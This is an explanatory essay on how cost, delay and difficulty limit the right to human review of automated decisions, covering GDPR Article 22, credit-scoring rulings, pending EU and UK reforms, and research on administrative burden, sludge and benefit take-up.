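# How cost, delay and difficulty limit the right to human review of automated decisions

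## The right to a human decision and the laws that grant it

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes with little or no real human involvement. Banks refuse loans this way, employers discard job applications and ride-hailing platforms shut drivers out of their accounts. Several laws let the affected person insist on human involvement. Most often this means human review, in which someone at the company or public body that runs the system reconsiders the decision at that person's request. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a French data-protection law of January 1978, which barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour on automated processing alone.

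A woman applies online for a loan of 4,000 euros to replace her car. The lender's system fetches her credit score, compares it with a cut-off and emails a refusal two minutes later, with a standard sentence about lending criteria. Nobody at the lender has seen the application. If she lives in the European Union, she very probably has a right to have a person there review it. But first she would have to guess that software had made the decision, and learn that the law treats such refusals specially. She would then have to work out whether to write to the lender or to the agency that supplied the score, and argue against the score without knowing what went into it. She would have no car in the meantime. What she must do to reach a human, and how many people in her position would manage it, depend largely on which kind of right the law gives them.

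### Why people want a human

The most obvious reason to want a human decision is the hope of greater accuracy. A person may notice that a bad debt on file belongs to someone else with the same name, or that the borrower has already paid it. People also want a chance to explain something the form didn't ask about, and many find it degrading for a machine to sort them without that chance. They also want someone to be answerable for the outcome, which is the purpose Rijo gives for the European rule.

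In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that none of the candidate justifications supports a general right to a human decision. Those justifications include accuracy across the whole population and the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons. Huq would rather give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". By contrast, Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, in addition to regulation of the systems themselves. They model this right on due process, the American legal tradition of notice and a hearing.

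These positions conflict less than the titles suggest, since Huq mainly opposes requiring a human to make the original decision, while Kaminski and Urban defend a right to challenge it. A model that errs less often than loan officers can still be wrong about a particular borrower, and its average accuracy doesn't help her. How much people lose by giving up also depends on which reason for review one accepts. A borrower who abandons a hopeless request loses very little if review exists for accuracy, but if it exists to give people a hearing, she loses something even though the refusal was correct.

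### Article 22 of the GDPR

In the EU, the governing rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing ..." that has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly" affects them. Profiling means the automated evaluation of someone's traits, such as creditworthiness.

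Article 22 applies only when three conditions are all met. First, there must be a decision, and a credit agency and a bank may each say that the other made it. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing. In its authoritative 2017 guidance, the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data-protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board, wrote that human involvement must be meaningful rather than token. Having an employee approve every score without examining it therefore does not take the decision outside Article 22.

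The third condition is that the decision has a legal effect or affects the person to a similar degree. A legal effect changes someone's rights or contractual status, as when an authority refuses a social benefit. The borrower had no right to the loan, so the refusal arguably has no legal effect, but it counts because it affects her to a similar degree. This conclusion is fairly safe because Recital 71, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, gives the "automatic refusal of an online credit application" as an example. Rijo notes that most targeted advertising does not meet the condition.

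The second paragraph of Article 22 contains three exceptions. An organisation may decide by software alone if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. A lender will usually rely on the contract or on consent, and the third paragraph then requires it to provide safeguards. Applicants must at least be able to obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Human intervention brings a member of staff into the case. Stating their view lets applicants add what the system did not know, such as a new job. The right to contest goes further, because contesting a decision makes little sense unless somebody can change it.

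Those minimum rights do not apply when a statute authorises the decision. That statute must set suitable safeguards of its own, so a benefit claimant's access to human review may depend on what a national parliament wrote. Organisations may use specially protected data, such as health or ethnicity, in decisions covered by Article 22 only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest. Article 22 contains almost nothing on procedure; the general duties on handling requests are in Article 12.

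### Two rulings on credit scores

For some years it was unclear whether, in a refusal like the borrower's, Article 22 bound the lender or the credit agency that supplied the score. SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to repay and supplies the score to lenders. One rejected applicant asked SCHUFA to disclose the data behind the score and delete entries that the applicant said were wrong. SCHUFA gave the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that the lenders made the decisions. The data-protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected the applicant's complaint, and the applicant sued.

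On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held, in case C-634/21, that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". The German court had found that banks refused loans in almost all cases where the score was poor. A narrower reading would have left a gap in the law, because the only company treated as making a decision would have been the lender, which did not know how the score was calculated. National courts still determine, as a question of fact, how strongly a lender must draw on a score. Borrowers can now seek review from the agency as well as the lender, though this helps only those who know they can go to the agency.

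The other ruling concerns what she can find out. A mobile-phone operator in Austria refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In case C-203/22, on 27 February 2025, the Court held that the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must submit that claim to the competent authority or court rather than simply refuse to answer. An Austrian court applied the ruling that May and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a compliant explanation. Rijo observes that most people discover an automated decision through the right of access, which lets them ask an organisation what data it holds about them and how it uses that data. Most people therefore have to file an access request before they learn that they could request a human review.

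The EU's newer Consumer Credit Directive, from 2023, gives borrowers more direct rights. It covers any creditworthiness check that involves automated processing, even if a human also takes part. National versions were due to apply from 20 November 2026. Borrowers can ask for an explanation, give their views and request a review of the decision, but they have to start the process themselves.

### Four forms of the right

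Laws that promise a human differ in who has to act, and when.

| Form | What sets it off | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ban by default | Nothing; the organisation may not automate unless an exception applies | A human decision, without having asked for one |
| Opt-out | A request before the decision | A human handles the case instead of the system |
| Review on request | A request after the decision | A human reconsiders the outcome |
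| Right to speak to a human | A request, usually during a sale or a complaint | A conversation, with no promise that the other party can decide anything |

Data-protection authorities read the first paragraph of the GDPR's Article 22 as a ban on certain automated decisions, while the third paragraph provides for human review on request. California's new rules let people opt out, with duties starting on 1 January 2027. Colorado's legislature wrote an appeal with human review into its 2024 AI law. The EU's 2023 directive on financial services sold at a distance is an example of the weakest form of the right. It lets a consumer who is dealing with a chatbot or similar tool ask for a person, chiefly to explain the contract.

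Opting out of an automated decision and asking for a review of one look alike but place different demands on people. Someone opting out does not yet know whether the system would have treated her well, so she has to weigh an unknown risk against a possibly slower queue. Someone asking for review knows what she has lost, but the decision already stands and the reviewer starts from a "no". Review is easier to distinguish from mere conversation, but a borrower is also more likely to miss that difference. A call-centre agent may read the refusal back to her without reviewing the decision.

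### Who has to act first

Every form of the right except the ban on automated decisions requires the affected person to act, and she may give up at any step. Time, paperwork, uncertainty and embarrassment therefore limit rights that a person must invoke more than protections that apply whether or not she knows about them. A ban protects a borrower who has never read the GDPR as much as it protects a lawyer, but when review is available only on request, the lawyer is more likely to get it.

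Lawyers have long disagreed about whether Article 22 is a right that people must invoke or a prohibition that applies automatically. It is worded as a "right" and appears in the same chapter as access and erasure, which people have to request. If people must invoke it, a lender could automate decisions freely until somebody objected. The Working Party's guidelines instead treated the first paragraph as a prohibition. The Court of Justice agreed in the SCHUFA case, holding that the paragraph lays down a "prohibition in principle", which can be breached even if nobody invokes it individually.

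If Article 22 is a right that borrowers must claim, a lender doesn't have to act on it until a borrower does so. If it is a ban, the lender must be able to identify an exception before it receives the first application, and a regulator can act against it even if no borrower complains. Fines can be large. Rijo connects Article 22 with a fine of 825 million euros on Uber.

Even so, the borrower gets less from the ban than the Court's language suggests. Her lender will say that the automated check was necessary for the contract, or that she ticked a consent box on the form. If either exception holds, the ban no longer applies and she is left with the third paragraph, which she has to invoke. In consumer lending, the ban therefore easily becomes a right to review on request, and how easily depends on how strictly "necessary" is read. On the Working Party's strict reading, automation is not necessary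 if the organisation has another effective and less intrusive way to reach the same goal, though an employer facing tens of thousands of applications might meet the test. On a looser reading, almost any online lender could meet it, because its speed and prices depend on having no staff in the process.

A ban also burdens people when an organisation ignores it. The SCHUFA applicant had to complain to an authority, go to court when the complaint failed and then wait for a judgment from the Court of Justice of the European Union. But that judgment changed the position of everyone with a credit score on file in the EU, whereas a successful request for review changes one decision. This wider effect is a better argument for a default ban than the effort it saves individuals.

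### How the law is moving

The United Kingdom has openly replaced a ban with review on request. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, with effect from 5 February 2026. An organisation may now take most significant decisions by software alone without fitting them into one of the old exceptions, though tighter limits remain for decisions that use specially protected data. Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about such decisions and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. On paper, a British borrower has a slightly longer list of rights than a German one, but she has lost the general ban, which protected her without her having to do anything.

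On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law that would have rewritten Article 22. The new wording would have dropped the right not to be subject to automated decisions and stated instead that such decisions "may be" taken, though only on the grounds of contract, law or consent. The contract ground would have applied even if a human could have taken the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that this shifted the provision away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, likewise described the change as a departure from a "general ban".

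The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were also reluctant to change Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed the first compromise text, from February 2026, for dropping the change. By April, a second text had reintroduced a change in a different form. An explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), presents this text as keeping the "prohibition with limited exemptions". It also describes a new recital 38, under which an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if software is not the only way to take it. In the third text, from late May, the Council of the EU (2026) returned to the wording of a right not to be subject to automated decisions. It kept recital 38, which now states explicitly that an organisation may automate a decision a human could also take.

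That recital probably matters more to the borrower than the restored wording. The ban would survive, but the contract exception would be easier to meet, so more people would receive automated decisions and have to ask for human review. Some who want more automation doubt that the change would have even this effect. *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), a letter in the German parliament's lobbying register, complains that the Council's second text is practically indistinguishable from the present Article 22. The complaint has some merit, because a recital guides interpretation but cannot override the article it accompanies. How far it loosened the exception would depend on regulators and courts, which have so far read Article 22 strictly.

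Further drafts followed the May wording. The member states' ambassadors agreed a negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026, two weeks after a first attempt failed, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Talks can start only when the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February. The proposal has already drawn more than 1,000 amendments there. None of these changes is law, and until the two sides agree, Article 22 stands as it has since 2018.

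The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation, but not to human review. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used for credit scoring, and the decision seriously affects a person who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person is entitled to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision but, as with human review under Article 22 of the GDPR, must ask for it. Because the decision need not be solely automated, Article 86 covers refusals signed by a loan officer, which Article 22 may not.

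The starting date of Article 86 has become uncertain. The AI Act originally set it at 2 August 2026. The Council of the European Union adopted an amending law on 29 June 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, 2026). That law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, to August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its date may not have changed. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, and a lender could argue that it has no such systems until the high-risk rules begin. A borrower who wants reasons in December 2026 has a stronger case under the right of access and the ruling in C-203/22.

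## Administrative burden, sludge and ordeals

When people have to claim a right, only some of those who hold it do so. Most of the research on the reasons comes from public benefits, where many people who qualify for food assistance or a tax credit never apply. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, collected American estimates of take-up, the share of entitled people who claim. Take-up was close to 100 percent for Social Security pensions and Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, but about two-thirds for food assistance and roughly half for cash welfare. They attribute the gap largely to procedure. Programmes for people on low incomes have to separate the eligible from the ineligible, and they do so by making applicants fill in forms and prove that they qualify.

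The borrower whose car loan a lender's software refused faces similar obstacles when she asks for a review.

### Three kinds of cost

Administrative burden is the sum of the costs a person bears in dealing with an organisation's procedure. Moynihan and colleagues divide it into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Herd and Moynihan's 2018 book, *Administrative Burden*, keeps this division, and ResponsiveGov's policy brief *Reducing Administrative Burdens* (2025) adapts its definitions from the book. These works are about government, but a lender's procedure can impose the same costs.

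Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a right exists, whether it applies and how to use it. They are high even for well-known programmes. In surveys that Moynihan and colleagues cite, 43 percent of people eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a large US tax benefit for low-paid workers, had never heard of it, and 33 percent wrongly thought they did not qualify. Article 22 of the GDPR is probably less well known than the tax credit, and the borrower also has to work out that the decision to refuse her was automated.

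Compliance costs are the time, money and documents a person needs to use the right. The borrower may need to find proof that she has paid off an old debt, upload three months of payslips and wait on hold. She is still without a car while she waits for the answer.

Psychological costs include stress, stigma, loss of control and fear of retaliation. The borrower may dislike explaining her debts to a stranger, and a driver shut out of a ride-hailing account may worry that the company will hold a complaint against him. In one survey of Americans who probably qualified for food stamps but did not receive them, 27 percent said they would not apply. Many did not want to depend on what they saw as handouts, or did not want to be seen paying with the stamps.

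A human reviewer can add to these psychological costs. For *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people whose applications for food assistance had failed at least once. Hostile caseworkers had made applicants feel like criminals, and some felt guilty or self-conscious even when the caseworker was neutral. The interviewees also tried a chatbot that explained the programme's rules, and some expected to speak more freely to it because they would feel "watched less". They were volunteers from an online forum, and nine had degrees, so we can't tell from the study how common the feeling is. The chatbot also made no decisions. But some people who would benefit from human review may avoid it because it involves a human.

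Organisations can partly choose who bears the administrative burden. The lender could fetch the record of the settled debt from the credit agency, or make the borrower send it. Moynihan and colleagues argue that governments often use such choices to make policy quietly, since lengthening a form attracts less attention than cutting benefits. They found that in Wisconsin, the administrative burdens of Medicaid, the health insurance for people on low incomes, changed with the political philosophy of three successive governors. Similarly, an organisation that must grant requests for human review can still decide how hard it is to make one.

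### Sludge and its neighbours

Administrative burden is a neutral term. Moynihan and colleagues distinguish it from red tape, which researchers usually define as rules without a legitimate purpose, because they expect many burdens to have one. But calling something sludge is normally a criticism. The word comes from the economist Richard Thaler, who wrote *Nudge* with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A nudge is a small change, such as a new default or a reminder, that steers people without forbidding anything. In *Nudge, not sludge* (2018), Thaler used "sludge" for "nudging for evil", which makes wise decisions harder.

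Writers disagree about whether sludge has to be deliberate. Thaler told a reporter that its two marks are "friction and bad intentions" (Quartz, *Sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels*). In *Sludge Audits*, Sunstein (2019) argues that organisations can also create it inadvertently. He considers deliberate sludge morally worse but thinks careless sludge can be particularly harmful. Sunstein's position is more useful for human review, because a borrower who cannot find the form for requesting a review is no better off if the web designer forgot to link to it, and a regulator could rarely prove that the designer did it on purpose.

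They also disagree about whether friction that does some good counts as sludge, and Sunstein has taken both sides. *Sludge and Ordeals* (Sunstein, 2019) treats any friction as sludge, good or bad, while *Sludge Audits*, from later that year, limits the term to excessive friction and calls sludge "bad by definition". In *What is sludge*, a review of Sunstein's 2021 book on the subject, Newall (2022) found that the book used the neutral definition again. Newall objects that if sludge can be good for people, it is no longer clear that governments should reduce it, and would prefer the word to cover every technique that leaves people worse off by their own judgment, whether or not it involves friction.

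Under the narrower definition, friction is sludge only if its burden outweighs its benefit. This is sensible for identity checks, where ten minutes spent proving who she is protects a borrower from a stranger who wants to see her credit file. But if the lender then demands a notarised copy of her passport by post, although she has already logged in with her bank details, the extra effort protects nobody and is sludge. An organisation can nearly always name some benefit, however, so much depends on who has to prove it. Sunstein would put a heavy burden of justification on officials who, for instance, demand information they already hold.

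In what follows, sludge means friction that makes it harder for people to get what they want or are entitled to, without enough reason, whatever the designer intended. It overlaps with some related ideas:

| Term | Defining feature | Example in a request for human review |
|---|---|---|
| Sludge | Friction without enough reason | The lender takes applications online but review requests only by post |
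| Dark pattern | Interface design that coerces, steers or deceives | A pop-up falsely warns that a review may lower her credit score |
| Ordeal | A cost meant to leave only those with most to gain | The lender demands a long personal statement to discourage casual requests |
| Protective friction | A cost that guards the person or someone else | The lender checks her identity before opening her file |

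Some dark patterns slow people down, but as Sunstein points out, a website can also do harm by making a bad choice very easy, for example with a bright button that accepts the refusal and closes the case. An ordeal becomes sludge if it fails to select the people it was meant to select.

### When a request is worth making

A simple rule shows how these costs lead people to give up. Let *p* be the chance that a review succeeds, *B* the value of success to the person and *C* the total cost of asking, including learning, compliance and psychological costs. A person who weighs these up will ask for review when

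*p* × *B* > *C*.

Suppose a successful review would save the borrower €400 in extra interest on a more expensive loan elsewhere, and that asking for one costs her the equivalent of €65 in time, documents and worry. If she thinks she has an even chance of success, the request is worth 0.5 × €400 = €200 to her and she makes it, but if she thinks the chance is one in ten, it is worth only €40 and she does not. Asking makes sense only if she thinks her chance is at least about 16 percent (€65 / €400).

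In both versions, the lender has made the same mistake, the form is just as long, and a reviewer might well overturn half of all such refusals, so distrust alone is enough to stop someone from making a good claim. Her distrust may rest only on a general belief that companies do not reverse their decisions, and she has little to correct that belief with because she cannot see how the lender calculated her score.

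The lender could get her to request a review without changing her beliefs. If it cut the cost of asking from €65 to €30, a request worth €40 would be worth making. It is harder to make small claims worth pursuing. At a cost of €65 and an even chance of success, nobody would ask for a review over less than €130, so a system that makes many small mistakes could leave nearly all of them uncorrected even if everyone knew their rights. The Austrian customer who went to court over a €10-a-month phone contract was a rare exception.

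The rule leaves out the value of being heard. Moynihan and colleagues cite social psychology research showing that people care about fair treatment at least as much as about the outcome. If the borrower would pay €30 to have someone listen, the request is worth €70 to her even at a one-in-ten chance of success, and she asks. The €30 depends on her expecting a real hearing, and a standard reply from a call centre would remove it.

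It also assumes that people act on their calculations, which they often don't. Sunstein's *Sludge Audits* describes an experiment by Joshua Tasoff and Robert Letzler with mail-in forms that people could redeem for money within 30 days. Participants put their chance of sending the form at about 80 percent, but only 31 percent sent it. Two reminders made no difference, nor did telling participants how few others had sent the form. When the researchers removed the need to print and sign a page, 54 percent sent it. The participants knew about the money and wanted it, so neither ignorance nor distrust explains the shortfall. Similarly, a borrower who intends to challenge a loan refusal may never do so.

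### Experiments in public benefits

In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) tested what happens when claiming a benefit becomes easier. They randomly divided about 30,000 people in Pennsylvania into three groups. All were aged 60 or over, on Medicaid, and probably eligible for SNAP, the federal food-assistance programme, but not receiving it. The first group was sent nothing. The second was sent a letter from the state saying that they probably qualified, with a number to call and, in most cases, a reminder postcard. The third was sent almost the same letter, but the number led to a non-profit organisation whose staff filled in the application over the phone and helped collect the documents.

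After nine months, 6 percent of the people who received nothing had enrolled, compared with 11 percent of those who got the letter and 18 percent of those who were also offered help. The offer of help did not attract more callers, since about 30 percent of people called in response to either letter, but around 60 percent of callers who got help applied, compared with about 31 percent of callers without it. Leaving out the reminder postcard reduced the response by about a fifth, whereas reminders did not help in the rebate experiment.

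Making it easier to apply tripled enrolment without clearly raising the share of applications rejected. Roughly three-quarters succeeded in every group. This is relevant to human review because organisations may fear that an easier procedure will bring many hopeless requests.

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo then did a calculation much like the one for the borrower. Applying takes around five hours, which they valued at about $75. Someone who qualified for more than the minimum benefit could expect $6,408 over three years if approved, so with a 75 percent chance of approval an application was worth about $4,800. If time were the only burden, people who did not apply were behaving as if their chance of approval were below 2 percent. Otherwise, stigma and other burdens would have to be as bad as losing around $4,700, some 60 times the value of their time. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo think it more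 likely that people underestimated their chances or did not know about the programme. The 2 percent figure is inferred from behaviour, though, and forgetting to apply would produce the same low number.

Bhargava and Manoli (2015), in *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, worked with the US tax authority to find out which part of a letter makes people claim. They wrote to 35,050 people who had left $26 million in tax credits unclaimed, about $740 each, even after an official notice. *Why are Benefits Left on the Table*, an earlier version of the study, reports that about 14 percent responded to simply receiving another letter. A simpler letter raised the response by 9 percentage points, and showing the amount of money at stake raised it by a further 8. Bhargava and Manoli found no such effect from letters meant to reduce stigma, or to make claiming seem less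 laborious or less likely to trigger an audit. This is good evidence that confusion kept people from claiming, but weaker evidence that stigma did not, since a few reassuring words in a letter may not change how ashamed someone feels.

Both experiments made claiming easier. In *Who Is Screened Out*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied what happened when the US Social Security Administration made it harder by closing some of the local offices that help people apply for disability benefits. They present evidence that the timing of the closures was effectively random, so comparing areas before and after a closure shows its effect. Applications from the surrounding areas fell by 10 percent, and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16 percent. Each postcode area lost 3.3 applications and 2.6 successful claims per quarter, so many of the people who gave up would have been entitled to the money.

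Crowding at the offices that stayed open seems to have been the main cause, ahead of longer journeys and lack of information. This suggests that an organisation could deter people from seeking human review just by having too few reviewers, without changing its form. A borrower who hears that the queue is six weeks long may not request a review.

### From benefits to reviews

None of the people in these experiments was seeking human review of an automated decision, but they faced obstacles similar to the borrower's: not knowing about the right, underestimating the chance of success, finding the procedure confusing and having to wait. Removing these obstacles would probably increase requests for review, though it is unclear by how much.

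The largest difference between applying for food assistance and asking for a review of a refused loan is the chance of success. Three in four applications for food assistance succeeded, so most people who probably qualified but didn't apply were making a costly mistake. Refused borrowers who don't ask for a review may be judging correctly, because most reviews will fail if the lender's system is accurate. In that case, a letter that persuaded everyone to ask would waste a good deal of their time.

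Delay can also reduce the value of success more for the borrower than for someone seeking food assistance. Food assistance continues month after month, but the borrower needs a car now, and a loan approved in two months may be useless to her. She can also try another lender, while a person who needs food assistance cannot easily go elsewhere. The borrower therefore loses less by giving up, and may do so more often.

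A review should be easier to promote than a benefit in one respect, because a lender already knows whom it has refused and is about to email them, whereas Pennsylvania had to find people who might qualify and hope they would open its letter. The lender could add a short explanation and a link to that email, similar to what worked for tax credits. But the state and the tax authority wanted people to claim, while the lender would have to pay for each review and might have to admit a mistake. An experiment with a willing organisation may therefore overstate what a legal duty would achieve with a reluctant one.

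The direction of these findings is more likely than their size to hold for requests for human review. Help over the phone tripled enrolment in food assistance, but the rise started from 6 percent, among older people on low incomes who had not claimed a continuing benefit. That result is not enough to predict that phone help would also triple requests for review.

### The case for making it hard

Some economists have defended burdens as a way to ration help. In the classic version, which Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser published in 1982, a government wants to help people in need but cannot identify them. If it makes applicants wait in line, people with well-paid work will stay away because their time is worth more to them. The government then spends less on people who need little help and can do more for the rest. Sunstein describes a related argument in *Sludge and Ordeals* that willingness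 to spend time measures how much people want something, without favouring the rich as a price would.

Applied to human review, the argument would be that reviewers' time is scarce and the lender cannot tell from a bare request whether it deserves attention. If asking is tiresome, and about equally so for everyone, people with little at stake would drop out, leaving those with much at stake. The lender could then give the remaining cases proper attention, and the time saved would be worth more than the good requests lost.

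These burdens are probably not equal for everyone. The same form takes longer for someone who reads the language poorly, and someone who is not allowed a phone at work has more trouble finding an hour to wait on hold. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo cite Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir, who argue that poverty imposes a "bandwidth tax" because urgent money problems use up the attention people need for paperwork. Illness and old age can have a similar effect. Sunstein adds that women do more of the administrative work in most households, so each new form adds to a larger workload. Herd, Hoynes and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation* that burdens are both a source and a consequence of inequality.

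The evidence from the office closures is similar. The largest falls were among people with little education and people with moderately severe conditions. Someone with little schooling probably needs the local office more than a graduate with the same condition. The same hours of effort would burden some people more than others, and automated refusals may well affect many people who are already short of money or time.

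The evidence on whether people with the most at stake persist is more mixed, and some of it supports the economists. In Pennsylvania, people who enrolled without any prompting received an average of $146 a month, compared with $115 for enrollees in the group that got the letter and $101 for those in the group that got help. The people who enrolled only because of the letter or the help were therefore less needy on average. They were also in better health. A supporter of ordeals could fairly argue that the obstacles had usefully screened out some people with less need.

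But about 70 percent of the people who got a letter never called, and they looked worse off than the callers. Their average yearly healthcare spending was $13,656, against $7,316 for callers, and English was less often their main language. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo suggest that they may include people in great need whom neither intervention reached. Deshpande and Li found clearer evidence against ordeals, since office closures reduced successful claims by a larger proportion than applications. The two studies are compatible because a letter changes the behaviour of people who open their post and can act on it, while closing an office hurts people who were already relying on help. Overall, the evidence shows that obstacles screen people out, but not reliably those with the least need.

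A further problem with using ordeals to ration human review is that they select, at best, people who care a lot about the outcome, who are not necessarily the people the system got wrong. A borrower who was correctly refused a large loan may fight for weeks, while one who was refused a small loan because of somebody else's debt on her file may give up after an hour. People with wrong decisions would be more persistent only if they had a fair idea of their chances, and someone who does not know what went into her score has little basis for one. Better reasons for refusals would discourage weak requests more than a longer form would, and would also encourage strong ones.

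Whether the saving is worth the loss depends on how often reviews succeed. Take 100 refused borrowers with the figures used above, and suppose each review costs the lender €50 in staff time. An ordeal that put off all of them would save the lender €5,000 and the borrowers €6,500, since each would avoid spending €65 to ask. If half the refusals were wrong, it would also leave €20,000 worth of mistakes uncorrected. The savings equal the losses when about 29 percent of the reviews would succeed. Below that, on these invented figures, deterring people would save more than it cost, unless one also counts the value of a hearing or of finding faults in the system. An ordeal that deterred only some borrowers would also waste the time of those who persisted, whereas a fee at least goes to someone.

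*Optimal Sludge* (Sunstein and Gosset, 2020) discusses the same trade-off for benefits, where requirements screen out eligible people along with ineligible ones. In its pilot survey, an overwhelming majority would let some ineligible people receive money in order to reach eligible ones, unless the number of ineligible recipients was very high. It should be easier to accept some undeserving requests for human review, because each takes an hour of somebody's time and ends with the same refusal, whereas an undeserving request for benefits may cost the public years of payments.

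A government that designs an ordeal is supposed to count the losses of the people it turns away, but a lender has no reason to. In the example, the lender saves €5,000 whether 5 or 50 percent of the refusals are wrong, and the borrowers bear the losses from the mistakes.

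## The steps from an automated decision to a human reviewer

The borrower has to get through about eight steps before a person at the lender reconsiders her refused loan. Each one imposes some of the learning, compliance or psychological burdens described above, and if she gives up at any step, the refusal stands.

| Step | Main cost | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that software decided | Learning | The refusal doesn't mention it |
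| Learning the reasons | Learning | The lender sends a stock phrase instead |
| Finding the route | Learning | The link is hard to find or missing |
| Proving identity | Compliance and psychological | The organisation wants documents she would rather not send |
| Gathering evidence | Compliance | Somebody else holds the records |
| Sending the request | Compliance | The form fails, or she puts it off |
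| Waiting while the decision stands | Compliance and psychological | The need passes before the answer comes |
| Getting a reply | Psychological | Silence, or an answer to a different question |

The closest well-studied procedures are requests under the GDPR or the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in which people ask a company to show them their data, delete it or stop selling it. A human review is probably harder to get, because a company can grant these simpler requests without reconsidering anything. But several of the studies concern data brokers, which sell information about people they have never dealt with, and a bank that wants to keep its customers may respond more readily than a broker.

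### Finding out and finding the way

The borrower can use the right of access to find out whether software refused her, but only if she knows about it. In *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*, Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2025) surveyed 400 people in Germany, France, Italy and Spain. About 72 percent had heard of this right and 29.2 percent had used it. Karnam and colleagues were surprised that the figures were so high and suspect that their sample may explain them. They recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and a fifth of those who had requested their data had done so for a research project.

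Poor explanations confuse people and waste their effort. The food-assistance applicants Jo and colleagues interviewed received such vague reasons for rejection that they often reapplied without knowing what to change.

People who know about a right may still not find the page where they can use it. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Privy*, asked 15 people to carry out privacy tasks on real websites, such as getting a copy of their data from YouTube. Participants who had never thought about privacy failed the YouTube task, and so did participants with formal privacy training. Most opened their profile, then the settings, then the privacy page, and got stuck. One worked out that the data must be in a Google account, because Google owns YouTube, but still did not find Google's download tool, Takeout.

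The position of a link can greatly affect how many people use it. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) cites a study of websites that let people opt out of the sale of their data. When the link was at the bottom of the page, the most common design, 1.4 percent opted out, compared with 12.2 percent when the site showed a banner. A lender that mentions human review only in its privacy policy can expect few requests, even from people who would like a review.

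### Proving identity

Obstacles continue after the first click. *Dark Patterns in the Opt-Out Process* (2024) criticises earlier research for examining only the opt-out page, since the steps around it may contain more manipulative design. A team at the University of California, Irvine, has followed such requests to the end. In the first of its studies, *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues, 2025), one researcher requested their own data from 454 brokers registered in California.

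Forty-five of these brokers wanted sensitive proof of identity, such as a social security number, an identity card or a selfie. Six received a full social security number, and only two of those six answered. Most of the brokers that replied said they had no data about the researcher, who had therefore given a name, an email address and often much more to companies that previously had none.

In a later study, *Let My Data Go* (2026), van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues sent data brokers 322 requests to delete data and 358 requests to stop selling it, known as opt-outs, in the names of two invented people. Californian law requires an identity check before a deletion but forbids one before an opt-out. Even so, 22 percent of the brokers checked identity for opt-outs, and 39 percent asked for more personal information than they seemed to need. The study left out more than 80 other brokers because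 they demanded details the researchers could not or would not invent, such as social security numbers. In early 2026 California's privacy regulator fined Ford about $376,000 for making opt-outs too burdensome.

A lender needs less proof than a broker, because the borrower already showed who she was when she applied.

### Why reasons are not evidence

Suppose the lender now tells the borrower that her credit history was too short and her debts too high for her income. She still can't tell whether the lender counted a loan she has already repaid, or whether leaving it out would have changed the result. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) uses a similar example to argue that laws and research have focused on explaining decisions and neglected the evidence people need to challenge them.

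According to Stewart, evidence lets people verify the data behind a decision, compare their treatment with that of similar applicants, and test whether different data would have changed the outcome. The right of access helps the borrower verify the data, but it does not give her other applicants' files or let her run the lender's model.

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission compared the results of iTutorGroup's hiring software across many applicants and could show that it filtered out people over 55. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. By contrast, the defendant in *State v. Loomis* (2016) could not find out how a risk-assessment tool had weighted the facts behind the score used at his sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged the problem but allowed the use of the tool.

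Stewart collected 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions, from 19 countries. Among the 120 that had ended, claimants with at least some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 cases (93 percent), while those without it succeeded in 1 of 11. In four cases the organisation had explained its decision in detail but the claimant had no evidence, and all four claims failed.

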